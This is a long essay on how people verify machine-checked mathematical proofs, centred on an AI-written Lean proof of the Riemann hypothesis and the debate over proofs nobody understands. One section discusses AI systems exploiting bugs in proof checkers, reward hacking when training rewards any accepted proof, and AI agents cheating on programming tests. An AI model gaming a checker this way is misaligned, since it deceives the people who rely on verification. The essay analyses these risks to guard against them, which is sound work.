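With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would be right 99.99% of the time. The correct answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so a few of the judges' "errors" may be defensible. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes in a different task, where the judges chose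 the better of two responses.

Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to predict how often the whole group will. Suppose someone tosses two coins. Checker A fails if the first coin lands heads, checker B fails if the second does, and checker C fails if the coins match. Each checker fails half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. Three independent checkers would all fail together an eighth of the time, but these three all fail whenever both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time.

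*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in the study were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models implied 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it comes from only 17 problems.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. They asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models made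 many errors individually, so using more accurate ones would have helped more than mixing families.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong side, because those answers look the same as correct ones.

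### Errors that someone is looking for

All these rates describe errors that arise without regard to the checkers. They fail when whoever produces a result keeps trying until something passes.

If 0.01% of random false proofs pass both checkers, the chance that at least one passes in 10,000 independent attempts is about 63%. At a rate of 0.2%, 500 attempts give the same chance. A producer that learns from each rejection or studies the checkers' code may need far fewer attempts, and one that already knows a suitable bug needs only one. The false proof in the Collatz case passed because of gaps in both programs, so a low error rate on random proofs would have been little reassurance.

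A proof checker's kernel gives the same result on the same proof every time, and its code is public, so a producer can privately try as many proofs as it likes and publish only the one that passes. Freivalds's test avoids this problem by making new random choices after the answer arrives.

An AI system can exploit a bug in a checker without any intention to deceive. If developers train the system by rewarding every proof that the checker accepts, a false proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a correct one. AI agents already cheat on some programming tests. This is a good reason to follow the Lean Language Reference in treating unreviewed AI proofs as possible attempts to exploit bugs rather than as honest work that may contain mistakes.

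Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. He helps develop Lean and had spent months on this problem, so his observation is good evidence that such attempts were uncommon. It is weaker evidence that they never happened, since a successful exploit might go unnoticed. AI systems had shown that summer that they could find the necessary bugs, so users were relying partly on the systems not trying to exploit them.

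A soundness proof is especially valuable against this kind of search. Testing shows how a checker behaves on the inputs someone tried, while the proof for con-leche covers every input, including those an adversary would choose. The adversary then has to find a fault in the compiler, the hardware or something else outside the proof.

Users can also recheck old proofs when someone fixes a bug or writes a new kernel, since nobody could have tested a false proof against a checker that did not yet exist. Rechecking is becoming harder as proofs grow. De Moura warned in October that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One project already had more than 50 million lines, and Lean users were proposing libraries of over a billion.

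## A worked case: the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was publicly accepted about a day after its release, and the people who checked it used most of the methods described so far. They had no written proof to read, only a four-page note and an archive of Lean code that Levent Alpöge posted on 20 November 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he says he left out a readable version because Claude's attempts had run to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't want to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He later called the page count a joke, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026).

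The note gives only fragments of the argument. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument starts from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis about curves over finite fields. Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea for adapting the method to whole numbers. He admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the proof, so a referee who got stuck could not have counted on him for an explanation. The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denied any cynical motive, and the checks that followed did not depend on believing him.

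### Reading the formal statement

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Alpöge's main theorem uses Mathlib's version of this statement, a single line of Lean named `RiemannHypothesis`. It has five parts, in this order:

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s". A complex number has the form x + yi, where i² = −1, and x is its real part.
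- `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` assumes that ζ(s) is 0. The underscore means that the assumption has no name.
- `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` assumes that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Since n can be 0, this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- `(_ : s ≠ 1)` excludes 1, where Mathlib's value for ζ is arbitrary.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is ½. Lean treats the fraction as a real number here because `s.re` is one. With natural numbers it would round 1/2 down to 0, which is the kind of detail a reader has to look out for.

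*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) shows that this statement was in Mathlib well before the proof existed. If the release used the genuine Mathlib, then neither Alpöge nor Claude could have weakened the statement to make the proof easier.

The archive contains four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" to mean a claim about a much wider family of functions, and Alpöge did not prove that claim.

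The three extra statements came with the release, so people had no earlier reviews of them to rely on. Artificial Wasteland went through them and found that a single symbol can determine whether a statement is true. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. One Dirichlet L-function equals ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ), which has a zero at about 9.06i, where the real part is 0. The statement about all Dirichlet L-functions would therefore have been false if it had used "greater than or equal to 0".

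### Sutherland's log

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the code on the day of its release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the results with the files that others needed to repeat them. By 22:05 UTC that evening they stood as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) | No errors; finished at 16:43 |
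| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | All 8,322 identical, byte for byte |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | No rejections; finished at about 18:17 |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted at 19:05, after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
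| Compare the five theorems with a Mathlib-only file of statements, using con-leche | All five matched |
| Run lean4lean on every module | All passed, five of them on a second attempt; finished at about 21:55 |
| Run the con-leche and con-ron versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Both declined the file |
| Run Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels on the exported proof | Still running |
| Run comparator from start to finish | Still running |

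The exported proof is a single file of 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. It contains the proof objects but not the instructions Lean used to build them.

Even after Alpöge's code compiled, there were good reasons to run other kernels on it too. The code used Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Trail of Bits had found a fault that put check marks next to a nonsensical proof. Maier points out that some of the code also skipped the checks Lean's front end normally makes. Skipping them is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, and in July Lean's kernel had accepted a contradiction.

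nanoda and con-leche were the most useful additions, because lean4lean shares some code with the official kernel and con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. He published the logs and files, so nobody had to rely on his run alone.

### Why "declined" and "timed out" are not rejections

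A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step that breaks the rules of the logic. It can also stop without accepting or rejecting the proof, as happened several times here.

The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped when they reached a data type in the proof that they did not support, one whose members can contain functions that return other members of the same type. Stopping is safer than accepting a data type without fully checking it, as Lean's kernel did in July. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the file. The lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't read the older version's core library, so Sutherland built a copy that could.

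The five time-outs came from proof steps that the kernel checks by calculation. lean4lean limits the number of steps for each task, and these calculations exceeded the limit. All five modules passed when Sutherland raised the limit. A higher limit lets the checker work longer under the same rules, so it does not help a false proof pass.

Nobody should count these results as passes either. If every checker had declined the file, or if the five calculations had never finished, part of the proof would have remained unchecked.

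According to Maier, Lean's two kernels had still not produced a result on the exported proof by the morning of 22 November, and comparator had not finished its kernel checks. Kevin Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator. The runs were slow because Lean's kernels use a single thread, so they do one piece of work at a time. Work that took nanoda nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads could take up to 37 hours on one.

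### The joint statement of 21 November

The Lean community blog published the joint statement at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, less than a day after Sutherland's compilation finished. It gives four grounds for "full confidence" in the proof:

1. The formal statement is correct. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Sutherland's comparison of the Mathlib files supports this, because it shows that nobody had altered the definitions.
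2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it, and they all got the same exported file.
3. The code proves the right statement. comparator and con-leche had both matched the theorem to Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels had accepted the exported file.

Axioms have no separate place on this list, but comparator checks them, and Sutherland had already listed them.

The second ground is stronger than it may sound, because a hardware fault or a hacked computer might corrupt one person's export but is very unlikely to corrupt dozens in the same way. People compare such large files by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each one. It is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. Volunteers also compiled the code in a sandbox with no network access and got the same file. They all used the same version of Lean, so a mistake in Lean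 itself could have affected every copy, but the separate kernels help guard against that.

The sources for the fourth ground disagree on one point. The Lean community blog lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but by Maier's account that kernel's run still had no result a day later. Another volunteer's run may have finished first, or the blog may be referring to the module-by-module check, which had finished. The discrepancy makes little difference to the case for the proof, because the official kernel had already accepted every module and separate kernels had accepted the export. The program comparator had also completed a full run on Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the inequality used Alpöge's proof, so that run had to check his as well.

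Buzzard reasonably waited another day or two for the remaining runs, though they were unlikely to change the answer. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at "approximately zero".

The joint statement certifies that Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is correctly stated and that Alpöge's code proves it. It does not cover his note's description of the argument or the unpublished pages Claude wrote, and it leaves other mathematicians to explain the new ideas. It also does not mention the theorems on Dirichlet L-functions, although Sutherland's checks covered them.

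### Who could take part

Compiling the original code took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, although Sutherland's run finished on the day of the release. Checking the exported file was far easier. Sutherland estimated that comparator would need about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on 64 threads. Most laptops have too little memory for this, but anyone could do it on a rented server without knowing number theory.

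The exported file works like the certificates that SAT solvers produce. Someone who downloads it from Sutherland's page doesn't have to trust him, because a sound kernel will reject the file if he has damaged the proof. They still have to check that it proves the right theorem, which they can do with a much smaller file that contains only the five statements.

Fewer people checked Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at first. The company asked Buzzard to look at it before announcing it in September 2026, and he would not vouch for it until he had compiled it on a machine that Anthropic lent him. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code then passed comparator, and that compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. A company that supplies both a proof and the computer that checks it could in principle interfere with the result, though Buzzard, an expert, had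 no obvious reason to suspect the machine. This was less of a concern for the Riemann proof, because dozens of people compiled and checked it separately.

The Fermat check also resolved less doubt. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was right, and he wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from formalising it. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof, so without the checks there would have been little reason to believe that Alpöge and Claude had found one.

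On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a much shorter version, also written by Claude. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for shortcuts between files, and condensed it again. They also replaced parts of the proof with new arguments.

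The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. Jay reports that it compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, which many desktop computers have. A person who would need 97 years to read the original could read this edition in just over five months. No mathematician had read all of it when Sernau released it, but reading the whole proof was now possible for the first time.

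### Masullo's draft

A human proof of a broader version of the hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, starting as a graduate student under Brian Conrad at Stanford, and his draft was 940 pages long. Conrad had been reading it closely for months. He and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the proof before announcing it.

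Alpöge's announcement changed their plans. Vakil posted the draft on his blog under the title *Hurried Announcement* (2026), describing it as "all human, with no AI" and "so far looking good". He asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). 财联社 lists an important calculation that may be wrong, an inference that does not hold, and placeholder text where the main theorem and its proof should be. Conrad said the draft was undergoing major revision. Masullo said he had known the draft contained many errors and had wanted about another year to correct them.

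This case shows how much harder it is to reach a verdict by reading, though it doesn't compare human and AI mathematics fairly, since one side published a finished proof and the other an early draft. One of the best-qualified readers had spent months on the draft and still could not say whether the proof worked. The AI models helped people find problems within hours, and a mathematician can confirm a reported error by looking at the step. If the models had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence, because different models often miss the same mistakes. A formal version of the draft would have revealed the missing proof immediately, since `sorryAx` would have appeared in its list of axioms.

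## Whether a checked proof that nobody understands should count as accepted

The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when nobody could explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Whether mathematicians should accept such a proof depends partly on what they mean by accepting it. They might mean believing the theorem, calling the code a proof, or treating the problem as finished and giving someone the credit. Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1979, partly about belief and partly about the word "proof".

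### Tymoczko and the proof nobody could survey

Thomas Tymoczko, an American philosopher, argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem forced mathematicians to change their idea of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument, which in outline is:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, formalisable and surveyable, which means that a person can go through it and check it in full.
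2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because checking the computer's calculations by hand would take longer than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer, and that trust comes from experience with machines and programs.
4. The proof therefore includes a kind of experiment. Mathematicians know the theorem a posteriori (partly from experience), not a priori (by reasoning alone).

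Tymoczko wanted to widen the concept of proof to include the theorem rather than reject it, and he accepted that this would expose mathematics to the kind of error found in experiments.

He used "survey" loosely, to mean either checking every step or taking in the whole argument. In 2006 the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler separated local surveyability, the ability to check each step, from global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps together prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, because a mathematician can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem without running any of the tests. When Alpöge posted his code, the Riemann proof was not surveyable in either sense.

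Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a brilliant mathematician writes a proof that a colleague can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller thought the same of a proof that only a computer can follow. Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993) defended a similar view and noted that surveyability and formalisability often conflict. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example of this conflict, because it leaves nothing out and is therefore far too long for anyone to survey.

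Teller's reply is a good answer to the claim that the four-colour theorem needs a new concept of proof, but it leaves open how anyone knows that the computer's work amounts to a proof in the old sense. Tymoczko was right that the explanation includes facts about computers. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with him on this in 1980 but saw nothing new in it, because calculation by hand is partly empirical too. Someone who multiplies Weis's two factors on paper has to trust her own accuracy, and a computer is much less likely to make a mistake.

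The logician Dag Prawitz held in 2008 that people know theorems proved with a computer only a posteriori, that is, through experience, but that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a mathematician's. McEvoy (2008) rejected the arguments for calling these theorems a posteriori in *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*. Prawitz's position is enough for deciding whether to rely on a theorem, since a belief can depend on experience and still be very secure.

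Computer proofs also differ from ordinary experiments. Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that extensive calculations had long suggested the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations covered only some of the infinitely many zeros, while Appel and Haken's programs tested every configuration their argument needed.

### Relying on a computer as one relies on memory

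In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that mathematicians could know the four-colour theorem a priori after all. Someone working through a long proof relies on her memory to keep earlier lines available for the next step. She doesn't normally reason that she remembers proving line 3, that her memory is usually accurate, and that line 3 is therefore probably true. If relying on memory made a proof empirical, almost every proof would be empirical.

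Burge argued that people may rely on what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. He then extended this argument to Appel and Haken's computer, because their program carried out the same kinds of reasoning that people use.

Burge later gave up part of this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he decided it was a large mistake to think that another person's word could give purely a priori support, because the listener has to see or hear the words. The same correction presumably applies to a computer's output, since people have to see it to read it. Burge still held that people are entitled to rely on others without first collecting evidence that those people are reliable.

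That entitlement does not easily extend to a language model. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) accepts Burge's argument for Appel and Haken's program but argues that modern AI models are too opaque for it to cover them. Nobody can inspect one and confirm that it reached its answer by steps a mathematician would recognise. The paper makes an exception for output that passes a proof checker, if the checker automates the way people check proofs.

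The Riemann proof fits that exception well, because confidence in it depends on the kernels, not on how Claude found the argument. But Burge's default trust applies only when there is no reason for doubt, and Lean's kernel had accepted a contradiction in July. By November, users needed positive evidence that the checkers worked, and the separately written kernels provided it.

### Proof as a social process

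The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different argument against machine checking in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They doubted that formal proofs would ever make programs trustworthy, and argued that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because someone has written a proof. Colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it, generalise it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. A machine's verification of a program is too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they thought it could not earn belief in the same way.

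The history of the four-colour theorem supports their account of how mathematicians come to believe things. Most doubts faded after other people simplified and reprogrammed the proof. But mathematicians relying on this process also missed John Walter's false assertion in the classification of finite simple groups for 40 years, and the process relies partly on weak evidence. For example, in *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton himself wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He mentioned that he knew Appel's son well and that Haken was modest about how much credit he and Appel deserved.

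The social process both catches errors and spreads understanding. A kernel can catch errors in a proof that nobody has read, provided that people have tested the kernel. They did so intensively in 2026, when they found bugs, wrote rival checkers and proved some of those checkers sound. This scrutiny of a few small programs gives people more reason to trust every proof they check. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore wrong to think that belief requires people to work through each proof, but checking a proof with a kernel does not spread understanding of it.

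The Riemann proof also went through something like the process they described. McBurnett lists what people did with it in its first ten days:

- Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, published a 265-page explanation that he had directed three AI systems to write, then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.
- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account, which identifies the steps it takes on trust.
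- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument, linked line by line to the Lean code.
- The company Axiom extended the method to a wider class of functions, though its result depends on three published theorems that it did not formalise.

This covers simplifying, explaining and generalising, and it happened far faster than in 1976. AI systems did much of the work, which matters little for whether the theorem is true, because the kernels had already verified it, but matters more for understanding. A 265-page explanation written by AI helps only if people study it, and ten days is too short to tell whether they will.

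Alessandro Masullo's rival draft got similar attention. About ninety people and their AI agents formalised it in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole proof depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. In this case the public process did settle whether the proof worked, days after experts had been unable to tell.

Most AI results will never attract ninety volunteers. McBurnett ran his own checks on the formal proofs from OpenAI's October release, and he says he understood none of the proofs. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a website collecting problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had dozens of AI-generated proofs by August. No expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of these proofs, and some submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so.

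### Is it a proof?

In December 2026 the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argued that the AI output is not a proof at all. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word.
2. An argument can do this only if mathematicians can understand it and share it with one another.
3. Nobody understands the AI output.
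4. The AI output is therefore not a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians constantly trust one another's results, but reply that a person could, in principle, check a proof alone. A person could also, in principle, read every line of Alpöge's code. The code passes their test if "in principle" ignores how long the job takes, but if time counts, the 15,000-page proof of the classification may fail. They could correctly answer that reading code line by line is not the same as grasping the ideas in it, but then their test is about insight rather than whether someone can check the proof without trusting others.

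Mathematicians may also come to understand the output. If they learn the argument from a 73-page account, De Toffoli and Duede could say that the account is the proof and the code never was. That use of "proof" is consistent, but it isn't the only one that is.

David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago leads to the opposite conclusion from De Toffoli and Duede's, which excludes proofs that a computer has checked in every detail. Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Alpöge's code fits this definition far better than a journal article does. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, calls the idea that mathematicians work to Hilbert's standard "a convenient lie", since he knows of nobody who ever submitted an article written strictly that way. Hilbert's definition therefore excludes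 most of what mathematicians publish.

The choice between them could affect who wins a prize or what a journal prints, but not whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or whether people are justified in believing it. Duede's work shows that knowledge and proof are separate questions. In 2024 he and Davey held that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque system if a suitable checker examines its output, and in 2026 he and De Toffoli held that such output is not a proof. Both claims can be true if someone can know a theorem without having a proof of it in the 2026 sense.

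In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) say that justification is not their main subject. They ask what makes a proof useful for all the purposes mathematicians have for it, and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong but very useful, since later mathematicians built on his methods for a century.

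One argument that correctness is not enough draws on a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav (1999), who imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop new concepts and methods while they search for proofs. The oracle might do less damage than he feared, since people could still ask it questions and try to work out why its answers were true. But Rav was right that a list of true answers would leave out much of what mathematicians want, even though anyone who knew the oracle was reliable would be justified in believing every answer.

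### An appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that people have verified in Lean. But in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

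Friedman's model is René Descartes, who accepted nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. A sceptic can try to picture a line that meets it in three, and failing to do so convinces her and gives her some feeling for why the claim is true. Lean takes over the sceptic's role by accepting a claim only once it has a valid proof, but the person who reads the result misses the experience of trying to refute the claim.

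This is too strict as a definition of knowledge, though it is sound advice on how to learn mathematics. Under this definition, even most of the mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups would not know that it is true. Hardwig's argument that it can be rational to rely on experts applies here too.

A Lean check is also an unusual authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it, use a different kernel, or submit false proofs to see whether the checker catches them. Few people can test an expert this thoroughly. Most people won't run these tests, so Friedman is right that they are trusting someone, but others can repeat the work of the people they trust.

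### Understanding as the aim

The Fields medallist William Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

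Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but few people could follow his write-ups. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, although many interesting questions remained. In his later work, he spent much more time explaining his methods. His theorems on foliations were correct, so checking them more thoroughly would not have kept other mathematicians in the field.

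Tao, another Fields medallist, fears something similar on a larger scale. He divides work on a problem into finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and giving it its proper place in textbooks. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, so he expects a growing backlog of proofs that have not gone through the rest. He concludes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof nobody can properly explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

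"Incomplete" is a better word than "unproved" because it doesn't suggest that the theorem is in doubt. Edward Swart looked for a similar word in a 1980 article and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Putting the Riemann hypothesis in that category now would be misleading, since the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for many published theorems.

AI-written proofs can be hard to learn from even when they are short enough to read. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology to the reader. Tao finds these traces useful because they show where to slow down, while AI text can make the routine and difficult parts look equally easy. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI proofs also tend to rebuild results from basic facts instead of citing well-known theorems.

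Checked code that nobody understands may also be of little use to the people it was meant to help. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a group of mathematicians' ongoing formalisation of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. Avigad and colleagues report that the group found it easier to throw the AI code away and write their own, still with help from AI, than to clean it up.

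### When understanding follows quickly

People can come to understand a checked result within a few days. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses with at most three parts each. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Much faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that every method's worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than 0. This lower bound doubles each time a certain fixed number of variables is added.

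On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked Lean proof. The refutation is an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic also posted its own refutation. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

Waiting for those simpler proofs before believing the refutation would have been a mistake. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on the hypothesis and lost that support as soon as it was refuted. A researcher who kept relying on them because nobody had explained the new algorithm would have been ignoring good evidence. The wait would have been short, but nobody could have known that in advance.

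Fifty years after Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that six mathematicians posted another proof in March 2026, after nearly a decade of work. The new proof led to a faster way to colour maps, but it still needs a computer and is in some ways more complicated than the earlier proofs.

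The difference may lie partly in the mathematics. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis takes only one algorithm and an argument that it is fast enough, which gives researchers something definite to simplify. A proof that works through hundreds of separate cases may have no simple idea behind it.

### Asking authors to explain

If understanding is a separate goal, institutions can ask for it separately. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers say they require this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public with the authors' names, and allows both authors and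 reviewers to use AI.

The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author could read out a script that an AI system wrote. It is also not evidence that the theorem is true. Tao suggests a stricter rule, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A live audience can interrupt and ask why a step works. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar proposal from a group of theory faculty, who advise hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

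Tao's rule makes sense for journals, but applying it to every public release would do harm. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts of his proof, so he would probably have failed the test. If he had kept the code to himself for that reason, nobody else could have checked, shortened or explained it.

Rules that apply only to AI-assisted work can also give authors a reason to lie about using AI. Buzzard (2025) started a Lean forum thread, *Discussion*, about a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl to require formal verification for AI-generated proofs. Riehl said she had deliberately set a higher standard than for human proofs, because a human author usually knows more than the paper contains and can often fill a gap. Timothy Chow replied that if admitting to AI help meant months of work with a proof assistant, many people would lie about it. Jason Rute had already met a doctoral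 student who hid that a language model had supplied a key idea for his thesis. STOC's rule avoids this problem because everyone has to make a video, whether or not they used AI.

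## Accepting AI-written code too large to review

By February 2026, AI agents at Anthropic had built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, for under $20,000. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions a processor can run, and this one could compile a working copy of Linux. De Moura (2026) writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that nobody was formally verifying it. People who want to rely on such a program can try formal proof or compare it with a separate version, as mathematicians do with long proofs. They can also run it and see whether it fails, which counts for little in mathematics but is the main evidence for most software.

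### Proving that a sorting function works

To prove a program correct, someone first has to write its specification. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the specification must require that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The first requirement is not enough alone, because a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would meet it. If the second requirement didn't count repeated numbers, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

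In Lean, both requirements fit into one statement:

```
theorem mySort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

The part before ∧ ("and") means that every number in the output is no larger than any number after it. `Perm` means that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

The proof depends on how the function works. Insertion sort, for example, removes the first number, sorts the rest, and puts the number back in front of the first one that is at least as large. If the function correctly sorts every list of a certain length, it also sorts any list with one more number. After it removes the first number, it sorts the rest correctly, by assumption. It then puts the number back where everything before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so the longer list is in order too, with no numbers lost or added. Since an empty list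 is already sorted, the function works for lists of length 1, then 2, and so on for every length.

This specification is still incomplete. It allows a function that tries rearrangements one by one until it finds a sorted one, which could take far too long because 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements. Someone sorting emails by date may also want emails with the same date to stay in their original order, which needs a third requirement.

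### Where verified software has failed

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of it translates programs correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith writes only programs that have a single correct meaning, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This method, differential testing, doesn't require anyone to know the right output in advance.

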